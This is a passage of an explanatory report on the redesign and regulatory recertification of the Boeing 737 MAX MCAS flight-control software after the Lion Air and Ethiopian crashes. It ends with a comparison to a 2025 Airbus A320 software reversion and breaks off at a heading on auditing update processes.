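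Some FAA engineers had already suggested grounding the fleet because the two crashes looked alike, according to the inspector general's account quoted in Airlinerwatch (2023). Officials at headquarters and in Seattle chose to wait for more detailed data. One engineer drafted an analysis that put the risk of fatalities at 13 times the relevant FAA standard but did not finish it, and managers did not review it, because detailed flight data were lacking.

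News coverage of the inspector general's review disagreed about whether FAA officials overruled their engineers. FLYING's *FAA Overruled Engineers on Boeing 737 Max Grounding, DOT Watchdog Says* says they did. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* says the FAA was waiting to obtain and interpret data and did not override internal recommendations. The difference is mostly one of wording, since officials heard the suggestion and the aircraft kept flying.

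The data arrived on March 13, after analysts had worked into the early hours on satellite tracking of the Ethiopian flight. That morning Boeing showed Bahrami the paths of the two flights laid over each other. Boeing also told him that investigators at the crash site had found the part that moves the flaps, and that it was in the retracted position, so MCAS could have activated. Bahrami said he went straight to Elwell's office and told him, "we need to ground the fleet." The FAA issued its Emergency Order of Prohibition at 3 p.m., the same day the Miami simulator tests were due.

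The FAA's decision to keep the fleet flying in November and December exposed passengers to far more danger than its much-criticized three-day wait after the second crash. At the sensor failure rate implied by the FAA's estimate, a fleet of 387 aircraft would have one failure about every three months. The chance of a failure during those three days was therefore about 3 percent, while at least one was more likely than not over the 19 weeks between the crashes.

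During those three days, the FAA would not ground the aircraft without evidence linking the accidents, while other regulators grounded it until they had evidence that it was safe. The FAA's approach protects airlines from groundings based on a coincidence. It is hard to justify when the regulator already knows of an uncorrected fault that could cause such a crash, because the aircraft keep carrying passengers during the days it may take to collect the missing data.

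When the FAA later set the conditions for the redesign, it no longer relied on pilots to act quickly and required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safe flight not depend on how promptly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

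## How the MCAS software was changed

Boeing had to meet that condition while keeping MCAS, because without it the 737 MAX would have broken other FAA rules. The company therefore had to change what could trigger MCAS, how far it could move the stabilizer, and what would stop it.

### Why the 737 MAX needed MCAS

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus A320. It decided to put larger engines on the existing 737 because it believed it had no time to design a new aircraft. The old engines cleared the ground by only 17 inches, so larger ones would not fit in the same place. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing mounted the new engines further forward and higher.

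The engines' new position changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack. A wing that meets the air at too steep an angle stalls, or loses lift. FAA rules require the control column to resist the pilot's pull firmly enough as the aircraft nears a stall, so that it is harder to raise the nose too far by accident. Near a stall and in tight turns, the 737 MAX's column felt lighter than the rules allow. The rules cover these conditions even though airliners do not normally fly in them.

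Boeing first considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but these did not solve the problem, so it turned to software that moved the horizontal stabilizer, part of the tail. An electric motor tilts the stabilizer to trim the aircraft, so that the pilot does not have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. The column moves the elevator, a hinged panel behind the stabilizer. At a high angle of attack, MCAS tilted the stabilizer to push the nose down, so the pilot had to pull harder to hold the maneuver.

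MCAS used the stabilizer in a new way, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The panel believed that the FAA would probably have required a separate analysis if its technical staff had known the details of MCAS. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator.

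### The original logic

The first version of MCAS worked in five steps whenever pilots flew by hand with the flaps up:

1. It took the angle of attack from only one of the aircraft's two vanes.
2. If the angle exceeded a threshold, which varied with speed, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second.
3. It stopped after a set amount. The maximum was 2.5 degrees at low speed, which took about nine seconds. At higher speeds the amount was smaller, because the same movement has more effect.
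4. When the angle of attack fell again, MCAS moved the stabilizer back.
5. If the pilot pressed the electric trim switches on the control wheel, MCAS gave way. Five seconds after the pilot released them, it could issue a complete new command if the reading was still high.

With a false high reading, the fifth step made MCAS issue another nose-down command each time the pilot responded naturally by correcting with the trim switches. A pilot who never touched the switches would get only one command. Each command also moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position, so several commands could add up until the pilot could no longer hold the nose up with the column.

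Pulling back on the column did not stop MCAS either. The 737 has a cutout switch that interrupts automatic nose-down trim when the pilot pulls back, but MCAS bypassed this switch because MCAS was designed to act while the pilot was pulling.

Boeing allowed four seconds for a pilot to respond. In that time the stabilizer would move just over one degree, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. If the pilot took ten seconds, as Boeing's test pilot had, the stabilizer would move the full 2.5 degrees.

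### How MCAS gained power during development

Boeing originally designed MCAS for a high-speed turn that the pilot gradually tightens. During flight testing, it found that the aircraft also had unacceptable stall characteristics at low speed, so it extended MCAS to correct them. The stabilizer has less effect at low speed, so MCAS had to move it further. The Joint Authorities Technical Review described this as a change from a "relatively benign system" to "a much more aggressive system."

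Michael Teal, the 737 MAX program's chief project engineer, and the program's general manager approved the redesign on the morning of March 30, 2016. Teal did not know then that MCAS relied on a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. About three hours after the approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. An FAA official who did not know about the redesign agreed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not determine whether the technical pilot knew about the redesign.

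The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety and hazard assessments as MCAS changed. The preliminary safety assessment, one of the certification documents, did not describe the extension of MCAS to low speeds. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, and important assumptions remained in Boeing's internal documents. An FAA engineer who read the submitted documents carefully could therefore have been evaluating an earlier, weaker version of MCAS.

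The panel also questioned how Boeing had calculated the risk. Boeing classed one type of MCAS failure as "hazardous," which meant its probability could be no more than one in ten million. To reach that figure, Boeing multiplied the probability of the system failing by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its flight envelope, the range of speeds and maneuvers it can fly. This allowed the system itself to fail as often as once in 10,000. The panel noted that using this factor was not standard industry practice. The factor came from guidance on choosing flight tests and, in the panel's view, was not meant for calculating the risk of a system failure.

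One certification test also used a much milder condition than MCAS could create. Boeing had to show that pilots could control the aircraft with the stabilizer out of position, and it tested this with the stabilizer off by 0.6 degrees, which is how far the pilots' electric trim moves it in three seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer faster than the pilots' trim did, and one full command at low speed moved it about four times as far as the 0.6 degrees tested.

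Boeing employees noticed both of MCAS's main weaknesses, its reliance on a single sensor and its repeated activation, before the aircraft entered service. In December 2015, an employee who did certification work on the FAA's behalf asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. In June 2016, another employee asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack data were faulty, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. The same month, after a test pilot had trouble with repeated activations, an engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague said he didn't think so, but added that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim."

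Boeing dismissed the last concern because it expected pilots to cancel each command completely with the trim switches, which would make ten activations no more dangerous than one. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), written by independent experts, reports that when the board's pilots tried this in a simulator, they could control the aircraft, but doing so took considerable attention and repeated trimming.

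These faults may have broken rules that already applied when the FAA certified the aircraft. An unsigned memo on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*, cites a rule that an aircraft must be able to keep flying and land safely after any single failure in its flight controls, without exceptional skill or strength from the pilot. That rule is hard to reconcile with a design in which one bad vane could trigger MCAS repeatedly, though Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the original certification had complied with the regulations.

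### What Boeing changed in the software

The revised software compares the readings from the two vanes once the flaps are up. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it switches off MCAS for the rest of the flight, along with speed trim, an older function that moves the stabilizer when the aircraft drifts from the speed for which the pilot trimmed it. Boeing allowed a difference of 5.5 degrees because air flows differently past the two sides of the fuselage and the sensors are not perfectly precise. A smaller limit would switch MCAS off unnecessarily more often, while a larger one would leave it on despite bigger errors.

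MCAS can still run on one sensor in some cases. If the wiring to a vane breaks, the aircraft can usually detect that the signal is invalid, and MCAS continues with the other vane alone. The FAA accepted this because it considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable. If one did occur, the other changes would limit MCAS to one command.

When the vanes agree to within 5.5 degrees, the software uses the middle of three values: the left reading, the right reading and its own previous result. If the previous result was 4 degrees and the left vane holds steady at 4, the result stays at 4 even while a faulty right vane swings between 2 and 7. The result changes only when both readings are above it or both are below it, so one erratic vane cannot pull it up or down.

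Boeing also removed the five-second reset. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle of attack rises above the threshold, and the angle must fall well below the threshold before MCAS can act again. If the pilot trims during a command, MCAS pauses. It can resume if the angle is still rising, but it cannot move the stabilizer more in total than a single command would. When the maneuver ends, MCAS removes only the nose-down trim it has added since the pilot last trimmed, so it no longer undoes the pilot's correction.

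Another limit applies if MCAS still activates several times. The software records the stabilizer's position when MCAS first acts and switches off MCAS and speed trim if the stabilizer moves too far from that position. Boeing set the limit so that pilots could always keep the aircraft level with the column alone, without trim or the cutout switches. The FAA does not expect the limit ever to be reached, because the other changes should prevent repeated activation.

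The next change dealt with the rare flight control computer failure that the wider review had uncovered. In simulator tests, faults in a computer's processor or memory pushed the nose down unacceptably, and Boeing reclassified them as catastrophic. A faulty computer could issue a bad command even with perfect sensor data, so comparing the vanes would not help. Each of the two computers now checks the other's trim commands against its own calculation. If they differ for a total of one second, the working computer takes over and blocks the other's commands. At the speed MCAS moves the stabilizer, it would move only about a quarter of a degree in that second.

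The new check caused a warning light to come on during Boeing's test flights because the two computers were working from slightly different input data. Boeing had to revise the software again.

Finally, Boeing repaired the AOA DISAGREE warning, a message that appears on the pilots' main displays when the angle-of-attack vanes differ by more than 10 degrees for over 10 seconds. Boeing had intended the message to be standard, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack gauge. Most of the fleet therefore lacked a working message, according to Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*. The update made it work on every aircraft. The FAA did not consider the missing message unsafe in itself, but required the repair because the new crew procedures depend on it.

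The AOA DISAGREE message and the MCAS comparison use different limits. If the vanes' readings differ by 8 degrees, MCAS switches off and a SPEED TRIM FAIL light comes on, but AOA DISAGREE does not appear. The pilots would know they had lost a function but would not be told that a vane was the likely cause.

### One stuck vane in both versions

Suppose that after takeoff the true angle of attack is 5 degrees. The right vane correctly reads 5, but the left vane reads 25. The pilots are flying by hand, and the original software is using the left vane.

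| Moment | Original software | Revised software |
|---|---|---|
| The flaps finish retracting | MCAS uses the 25-degree reading and starts moving the stabilizer nose-down | The software compares 25 with 5 and finds a gap far above the limit |
| Over the next nine seconds | The stabilizer moves up to 2.5 degrees | MCAS and speed trim switch off for the rest of the flight, and warning lights come on |
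| The pilot trims nose-up, then releases the switch | The release resets MCAS | The trim stays where the pilot left it |
| Five seconds later | MCAS begins another nose-down command | Nothing happens |

The original MCAS becomes dangerous more quickly when the pilot trims only briefly. With the flaps up, the pilot's electric trim moves the stabilizer at 0.2 degrees per second, which is slower than MCAS. The pilot must trim continuously for about 12 seconds to cancel a full 2.5-degree command. If the pilot trims for only three seconds, that reverses 0.6 degrees before MCAS adds another 2.5. The stabilizer is then 4.4 degrees further nose-down than at the start, less than half a minute after the first command began.

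The revised software would still protect the pilots if the comparison between the two vanes failed. MCAS can now act only after the reading crosses the threshold from below, which would not happen here because the left vane was already reading too high before the flaps came up. If MCAS started anyway, it could issue only one command.

The patch stops the stabilizer from moving on a false angle-of-attack reading, but it can't repair the vane that produced the reading, so the pilots would still have a difficult few minutes. The aircraft uses the angle of attack to correct its airspeed and altitude readings, so a bad vane can make the captain's instruments disagree with the first officer's. It can also set off a false stall warning, which shakes the control column.

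### What software could not supply

Much of the remaining work was on the aircraft and with the people who maintain and fly it. It had four parts:

- **Wiring.** Boeing rerouted the wiring that broke the separation rule in 12 areas of the electronics bay and tail. The rule dates from 2007, so it applied to the 737 MAX but not to earlier 737s.
- **Sensor checks.** Airlines had to test both vanes on every aircraft before it returned to service, using a fixture that holds the vane at a known angle. The Lion Air aircraft had crashed with a replacement sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated. The repair manual now requires a final independent check.
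- **Crew procedures.** Boeing added or revised eight procedures in the approved flight manual. They cover a runaway stabilizer, failed or badly positioned trim, and disagreements in airspeed, altitude or angle of attack.
- **Training.** US airline pilots had to complete special training before flying the aircraft again, including a session in a full flight simulator.

The old runaway-stabilizer procedure was hard to apply partly because it covered only continuous movement, and MCAS had moved the stabilizer in separate bursts. The new procedure also covers movement that is wrong for the flight conditions, which includes those bursts. Pilots must now memorize the step of controlling airspeed with the thrust levers, and the procedure includes a note that flying more slowly makes the manual trim wheel easier to turn. Boeing's data showed that turning the wheel could take more than 50 pounds of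 force even in normal flight conditions. The FAA has no numerical limit for that force and requires only that pilots not need exceptional strength.

Simulator training went against one of Boeing's main commercial goals, which was for pilots of the previous 737 to move to the 737 MAX with no more than computer-based lessons. In 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, because presenting it as new might have a "greater certification and training impact." The FAA's advisory board once thought computer-based training was the right level for the redesigned MCAS, but it later reviewed and accepted the simulator session.

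Procedures and training can also take the place of more effective design changes. The *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25* memo makes this criticism of the cockpit warnings. A faulty vane can trigger the airspeed and altitude warnings together, both in amber. Pilots respond to the altitude warning by checking a setting, while the airspeed warning requires a checklist whose first steps they must perform immediately from memory. The advisory board asked Boeing to clarify which warning takes priority, but that request was still open when the FAA lifted the grounding.

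### Why two sensors may be enough

Comparing two sensors can reveal a fault but not which sensor is right. If one vane reads 5 degrees and the other 25, the software has no direct way to choose between them. With three sensors, it could ignore the one that disagreed with the other two and keep MCAS running.

According to the FAA, the software does not need to choose, because the aircraft is safe with MCAS off. The agency has also said that the 737 MAX would not meet its rules without MCAS. Both can be true because the rules are stricter for a fully working aircraft than for one with a failure. In normal operation, the control column must have the required feel. After a single failure in a system such as MCAS, the pilots must still be able to control the aircraft safely, and it must still handle well enough to continue the flight and land.

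At first there was little evidence that the 737 MAX could fly safely without MCAS. In the original certification, Boeing flew turns with speed trim and MCAS off only up to 1.6 times the force of gravity, and it stopped its stall tests one second after the stall warning. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought this testing too limited to justify letting crews fly on without restrictions on their maneuvers. Boeing later flew turns to about twice the force of gravity and found nothing unsafe. After the accidents, Boeing and the FAA tested a wide range of stalls, and the FAA concluded that the aircraft met its stall requirements with or without MCAS. Switching MCAS off is therefore a reasonable response to conflicting sensors, but switching off a function the aircraft needed to stay under control would not be.

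The comparison also cannot detect an error that both vanes share. If both read 15 degrees too high, they agree, so MCAS may act when it should not, and the pilots would get no AOA DISAGREE message. The limits on MCAS's movement would then have to protect the aircraft. Europe's aviation regulator asked for a third source of angle-of-attack data. If that source worked differently from the vanes, it could expose a shared error as well as settle a disagreement between them.

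## What regulators demanded before the 737 MAX flew again

In the 737 MAX's original certification, Boeing employees approved some of the evidence on the FAA's behalf. When the FAA reviewed the redesigned software before lifting the grounding, it delegated none of the compliance findings, the formal decisions that a design meets a particular rule. The review took over 60,000 hours, and more than 40 engineers, inspectors, pilots and support staff worked on it full time.

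Boeing still produced most of the evidence. Under the FAA's normal procedure, the applicant writes the analyses and runs the tests, while the agency reviews a selection of the data and may repeat any test. For the 737 MAX, the FAA ran about 50 hours of its own flight or simulator tests and analyzed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's. It therefore relied heavily on Boeing's honesty and competence in testing, though it had some protection because it had to accept each test plan in advance and confirm that the equipment matched the design under review.

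### Tracing every failure

The central document was an integrated system safety analysis covering MCAS, the older speed trim function, and the systems that send them data or carry out their commands. Boeing had also analyzed the flight control computers and the stabilizer separately. The FAA found a single document easier to check because FAA staff could trace a failure from one system to the next without searching several reports or relying on Boeing's design software.

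Boeing used three standard methods of safety analysis. A functional hazard assessment rates how bad it would be if each of a system's functions failed. A failure modes and effects analysis examines what happens when each part breaks. A fault tree starts with a disaster, such as a runaway stabilizer, and works backward to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

Fault trees can underestimate risk when failures share a cause. Suppose, with invented figures, that a runaway requires two wires to fail, and that each fails once in 100,000 flight hours. If the failures are independent, both will occur in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, which easily meets the FAA's guideline of about once in a billion hours for a catastrophic failure. But if the wires run in the same bundle and a single chafed spot can short both, the runaway happens as often as the chafing. If the chafing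 happens once in ten million hours, the runaway is a thousand times more frequent than the fault tree's estimate.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) describes a search for shared causes of failure. The search showed that damage to one wire bundle, which carried both the power and the command signals, could make the stabilizer move without a command. Reviewers found this fault because they examined the whole stabilizer control system. Testing MCAS with a bad sensor would not have revealed it, because the fault involved neither MCAS nor the sensor.

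The FAA concluded from the integrated analysis that the redesign left no failure requiring a fast reaction from the pilots, and no other single failure that could be catastrophic. It checked the first conclusion by having pilots fly the failures in simulators.

### Standards for developing the software

The FAA also examined how Boeing and its supplier, Collins Aerospace, had developed the software. Nobody can test every combination of inputs a flight control computer might receive, so aviation regulators also look for evidence that the developers worked methodically.

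The industry standard DO-178B requires software developers to plan their work, show that the code meets its written requirements, control versions and track known problems. A second standard, ARP4754A, covers the larger system, including whether the requirements are correct and complete. Boeing had to trace each requirement from the aircraft's design down to the supplier's software and back again. The FAA also checked the records that identify which files make up the approved version.

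The distinction between the two standards matters because the original MCAS did what its designers had specified. One requirement was to push the nose down again five seconds after the pilot trimmed, so code that met every requirement could still be dangerous. DO-178B offers little protection against a dangerous requirement. ARP4754A is meant to catch one, but depends on people questioning the assumptions behind it. EASA found weaknesses in Boeing's original safety assessments and in how the company had checked and recorded its assumptions about pilots. The agency audited Boeing and Collins to see whether they were now following the improved process.

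### Failures in the simulator and in the air

FAA test pilots tested the failures in an engineering simulator, a cockpit that runs a detailed model of the aircraft, to check whether Boeing had rated each one correctly. They also confirmed in flight that the aircraft could keep flying safely and land after losing MCAS and speed trim completely.

The other major discovery was a flight control computer failure that required a quick response from the pilots. According to the FAA's summary, the safety analysis revealed it, but the agency's independent advisers wrote that it emerged during simulator certification tests. Both probably contributed, since analysis can identify a faulty processor as a possibility, but simulator tests with pilots are needed to show how little time there is to react.

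Some of the evidence was indirect. The revised software extends MCAS to slightly lower speeds, but the aircraft can stall at those speeds only when it is very light and close to the ground. Testing this in flight would be too dangerous, so Boeing relied on simulation. It also argued that flight tests of one 737 MAX variant, the 737-7, applied to the others, and that simulator results for the 737-8 applied to the longer 737-9. This is reasonable where the variants share the same software and handle similarly, but it means nobody repeated every test on every variant.

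Boeing also included changes in the patch that the accidents did not require. The new software replaced the old version and changed how the autopilot behaves when the aircraft flies too slowly. In some modes, the autopilot now disconnects one second after the stall warning starts. EASA had asked for improvements in this area after its own simulator tests. Adding them to the same release avoided a second round of approval but gave the reviewers more to check.

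### Trials with airline crews

After the first crash, the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying based on an assumption it had not tested about how pilots would respond. For the redesign, it required trials with ordinary airline pilots. Four crews took part, three from the United States and one from abroad, each with a captain and a first officer. None of the pilots were managers or examiners. Specialists from EASA and Transport Canada, the European and Canadian regulators, observed.

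Boeing chose seven scenarios that it expected crews to find hard to detect or manage, and the FAA accepted them. In one, an angle-of-attack vane broke off at liftoff. Others included a vane reading 40 degrees too high, a vane with an error just too small for the software's comparison to detect, and a faulty computer moving the stabilizer during manual flight. Each crew flew at least four of the seven, without instructions on what to do.

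The trials were realistic, but four crews are far too few to measure how often pilots would fail. Even if half of all airline crews could not handle a particular failure, four crews picked at random would all succeed about 6 percent of the time. Each crew might fly only some of the scenarios, so fewer than four may have faced any given one. Trials of this size can expose a confusing warning or an unworkable checklist, but they could not have confirmed the FAA's earlier assumption that only one crew in 100 would fail.

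The redesign made this weakness less serious, because pilots can now keep control with the column alone and have time to recover from a mistake.

A second group of airline pilots tested the procedures and training in September 2020 at London's Gatwick Airport. They came from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union, and one had relatively little flying experience. The four regulators ran the tests together and found three places where the checklist for unreliable airspeed needed refining. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), the resulting changes were minor.

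### The Technical Advisory Board

The FAA also wanted a check on its own work, because the office that oversaw Boeing was judging the redesign of a system the agency had already approved. The FAA appointed a Technical Advisory Board of its own specialists who had not worked on the original certification, along with experts from NASA, the US Air Force and the Volpe Center, a government transportation research institute. The members were independent of the project, but all of them worked for the US government.

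The board reviewed the design, flew the simulator and challenged the assumptions of both Boeing and the FAA office. In its report, published by the FAA, it set 11 tasks that had to be finished before the aircraft returned. Among them were these:

- Boeing had to deal with the computer failure, and the board then tested the new protection in the simulator.
- Boeing had to show that its analysis covered combined failures of the trim system and the spoilers, which are panels on top of the wing.
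- Boeing had to explain the root cause of an error in a fault tree for a stabilizer runaway at low altitude.
- The FAA office had to audit how Boeing developed the system.

The spoiler question shows what an outside reviewer can add. The spoilers had no part in either accident, and Boeing had already analyzed failures component by component. The board also wanted an analysis that started with the whole aircraft, to make sure the first method had not missed a dangerous combination.

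All 11 tasks were complete by November 2020. The board had named eight more that did not need to delay the return, and four of these were still open, including which cockpit warning should take priority and whether pilots of all large airliners should receive extra training on trim. The board justified waiting partly because most of these tasks also applied to the previous 737 generation, which had flown more than 190 million hours without MCAS. That record is good evidence that the older cockpit is safe in general, but weaker evidence about the rare failures in which several warnings appear together.

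### From six weeks to 20 months

A Boeing official told pilots in November 2018 that the software changes would take about six weeks. The FAA lifted the grounding almost two years later.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2019 | An FAA board tests an early version of the new software and finds that pilots need only ground training |
| June 2019 | The FAA discloses that Boeing must deal with the flight control computer failure |
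| September 2019 | Boeing and the Technical Advisory Board discuss the missing analysis of the spoilers |
| August 2020 | The FAA publishes its proposed directive, and Boeing completes the final integrated safety analysis |
| September 2020 | Four regulators evaluate procedures and training at Gatwick |
| November 2020 | The FAA approves the design, lifts the grounding and issues the final directive |

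Fehrm (2020), in *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*, an analysis for the aviation site Leeham News, argued that the only essential repair was a tiny one, to stop MCAS from resetting whenever the pilot trimmed, because pilots could easily have handled one wrong command. The requirements then grew as investigators examined how Boeing and the FAA had missed the danger.

He is probably right about the accidents, since the repeated commands overwhelmed the crews. But releasing only that change would not have fixed the computer failure or the wiring. The few lines of code might well have been ready in six weeks. Much of the remaining time went into finding other problems and proving that the additional repairs worked.

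Each software change also made some earlier evidence out of date. In March 2019 the FAA's training board found that the 737 MAX handled no differently from the previous generation, even with MCAS switched off, and concluded that pilots did not need flight training. It made this finding conditional on the software not changing. Boeing then modified the software several times, so the board had to evaluate the final version, and this time it concluded that pilots needed simulator training. By making its first finding conditional, the board avoided a problem seen in the Autopilot recall, where Tesla adjusted the remedy after releasing it.

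Public comment took a few more months. The FAA received about 230 submissions on its proposed directive, including some from crash victims' families, pilots' unions, airlines and foreign regulators. The agency corrected two checklists and some details but did not change the design. When the FAA published the final directive, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA 2020) judged the engineering fixes "sound".

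According to the FAA (2020) order that ended the grounding, the directive and the approved design together addressed the unsafe condition. Before returning each aircraft to service, airlines still had to install the software and verify the installation, change the wiring, test the sensors and fly the aircraft once without passengers. They also could no longer dispatch a 737 MAX with one of its two flight control computers out of action, because the new software needs both so that they can check each other.

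### Why regulators reached different decisions

Before the crashes, regulators outside the United States generally relied on the FAA's work when they approved an American aircraft. Boeing and the FAA had not flagged MCAS to EASA as new or critical, so the European agency had not studied it closely. After the second crash, EASA decided to form its own judgment. It reviewed the redesign and also studied the flight controls, autopilot, displays, warnings and air data sensors more broadly.

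That study led EASA to impose two limits that the FAA did not. EASA prohibited a type of approach that requires especially precise navigation, because Boeing had not done suitable tests with failed sensors and EASA's own simulator results were not fully satisfactory. It also raised the minimum height for using the autopilot, because Boeing had assumed pilots would notice an autopilot fault within half a second, and EASA thought Boeing had not justified a figure below one second.

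Regulators disagreed most clearly about the stick shaker, a stall warning that a faulty vane can keep active for the rest of the flight. EASA found that the old procedure for unreliable airspeed gave the crew too much work, so it let pilots stop a false warning by pulling a circuit breaker. Canada also allowed this and trained its pilots to do it.

The FAA tested the same idea and rejected it. Six pilots of different heights flew 42 test cases in simulators. All could eventually reach the breaker, but not with their seat belts and harnesses properly fastened, and one had to leave his seat. In one test, pulling the wrong breaker silenced the warning but created new hazards that went unnoticed.

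The FAA showed that the remedy could be dangerous, while EASA showed that the noise and shaking add to the workload in an already difficult situation. They disagreed about how serious a false warning was. The FAA rated it "major," meaning it reduces safety margins but leaves the crew able to do their work, and its rules do not require a warning at that level to be silenced. Regulators studying the same Boeing data could therefore reach different decisions without either making an error.

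EASA also wanted a third source of angle-of-attack data. Successive generations of the 737 had come to use this data in more systems, so one bad vane now affects much of the cockpit even when MCAS is off. A third source could spare pilots much of the resulting confusion. Commenters asked the FAA to require one, but it refused because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS, as EASA's flight tests confirmed. EASA accepted that the aircraft was safe enough to return without a third source, provided Boeing developed the improvement for the 737-10, the largest variant, and later added it to aircraft already in service.

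Brazil cleared the aircraft within days of the FAA, and Canada and EASA followed in January 2021. China, one of the first countries to ground it, issued its own directive in December 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. FAA approval was therefore no longer enough for other countries, and Boeing had to satisfy each regulator separately.

### Did the FAA examine enough of the aircraft?

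How strict the review was depended partly on how the FAA classified the patch. The agency found the change neither "substantial" nor "significant." A substantial change is so extensive that the whole design needs a complete new investigation. A significant change alters the aircraft's general configuration or the assumptions behind its certification. A change can be major, and so require the FAA's approval, without being either. Boeing therefore had to show that the new software met the rules that already applied to the 737 MAX, but the FAA did not recertify the entire aircraft under the latest rules.

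The FAA has approved every new version of the 737 since the 1960s as an amendment to the same original certificate, and parts that a new version inherits can often stay under older rules. The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, a labor union, and families of the people killed on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 objected that this practice lets a manufacturer repeatedly modernize an old design while avoiding newer requirements. Some commenters wanted the FAA to review every new version as if it were a new aircraft.

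The latest rules would have required the 737 MAX to have a modern central system that sorts cockpit warnings for the pilots, but Boeing could keep the older arrangement of separate lights and messages because earlier 737s had it. The crews in both fatal crashes faced many warnings at once, and EASA found several weaknesses in the older arrangement.

The FAA's classification is itself open to question. The original certification rested partly on the assumption that pilots would respond to MCAS quickly and correctly, which the crashes had shown to be false. The unsigned memo *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25* attributes the overlooked computer failure to a similar mistake, assuming unreasonably short reaction times. If the first certification was wrong on these points, its conclusions about other systems may also deserve less trust.

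In its defense, the FAA said that the redesign made an existing function more robust and did not change the aircraft's configuration. Beyond the altered code, the agency had also evaluated related systems in every phase of flight. For the cockpit warnings, it relied on the safe record of the previous 737 generation, which uses a similar arrangement.

EASA's wider study is the best available evidence on whether the FAA or its critics were right. EASA examined Boeing's hazard assessments for six systems and found no unsafe condition, which supports the FAA's decision not to start over. But it also found that some simulator results differed from those Boeing had recorded as expected, and that Boeing had given too little thought to human behavior. EASA concluded that the problems in how Boeing had developed MCAS "were not an isolated case." It let the aircraft return with known failures to meet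 the rules on lightning and strong radio signals, after checking that they did not affect MCAS. The critics were therefore right that the faults in Boeing's process extended beyond MCAS, although EASA found no comparable danger elsewhere.

### The record since the return

The 737 MAX had no fatal crashes between its return to service and the end of 2025. Before the grounding, it had two in less than two years, with a fleet that never exceeded 387 aircraft. That is at least one crash per roughly 400 aircraft-years. The fleet averaged well over 1,000 aircraft from 2022 to 2025, so at the old rate about ten or more crashes would have been likely. Chance alone cannot plausibly explain why there were none, so the repair almost certainly worked. However, the record does not show how much of the improvement came from the software and how much came from the new training, procedures and sensor checks.

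In April 2021 Boeing told airlines to stop flying some 737 MAX aircraft because of a fault in the electrical grounding of certain cockpit equipment. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not reinstalled the bolts that held it. Nobody died, but the FAA grounded 171 aircraft for inspection. The recertification could not have prevented the blowout, because the FAA had examined whether the redesign was safe, not whether the factory would build each aircraft correctly.

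The improvements that Boeing promised EASA have taken much longer than the patch. In December 2022, Congress exempted the unfinished 737-7 and 737-10 from a deadline that would have forced Boeing to give them modern warning systems. In return, it required Boeing to add another source of angle-of-attack data, calculated from other sensors, and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Airlines must have both on every 737 MAX within three years of the 737-10's certification. Boeing was still seeking that certification at the start of 2026, more than seven years after the first crash, so the three years had not yet begun.

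This shows the risk of letting an aircraft return to service on the promise of later improvements. Regulators had strong leverage while the fleet was grounded, because Boeing could not deliver aircraft until it met their demands. Once the 737 MAX was flying again, the remaining work depended on the schedule for another variant. That may be acceptable for an improvement that both agencies saw as desirable but not essential, but it would be a poor arrangement for anything on which safe flight depends.

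### The Airbus A320 and its older software

Aviation regulators can also get software changed within days, as a case in November 2025 showed. On October 30, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without a command from the pilots, injuring passengers. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in one of the computers that control the elevators and ailerons, which pitch and roll the aircraft. The vulnerability affected a recent version of that computer's software.

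On November 28, Airbus told airlines to act, and EASA issued an emergency directive requiring them to replace or modify the affected computer before the next flight with passengers. About 6,000 aircraft were affected, more than half of the A320 family in service. Most needed the previous software version reloaded, which took a few hours per aircraft. Others needed different hardware. By December 1, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the change.

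Reverting was quick because regulators had already approved the older version and airlines had flown with it for years. Airbus had to establish that the older version did not share the vulnerability and still worked with the rest of the aircraft, but it did not have to design anything or collect new evidence about how the software behaved.

Boeing could not revert to an earlier version in 2019, because the 737 MAX had entered service with the dangerous version of MCAS and did not meet the rules without MCAS. Even when reverting is possible, the aircraft loses whatever the newer version had improved.

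The A320 case also shows that approval before release can miss faults, since the vulnerable version had gone through that process. An older, proven version made it possible to correct the fault in days.

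## Regulators that approve updates before release

Reloading the A320's older software was quick partly because regulators had approved that version long before anyone needed it. Regulators can also do some of their work before an update exists. European car regulators audit the process a company uses to make updates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agrees in advance with medical device makers which changes they may make and how they must test them. Both approaches require more checking before release than NHTSA's recalls and less than the review of the 737 MAX.

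### Auditing the process behind the updates

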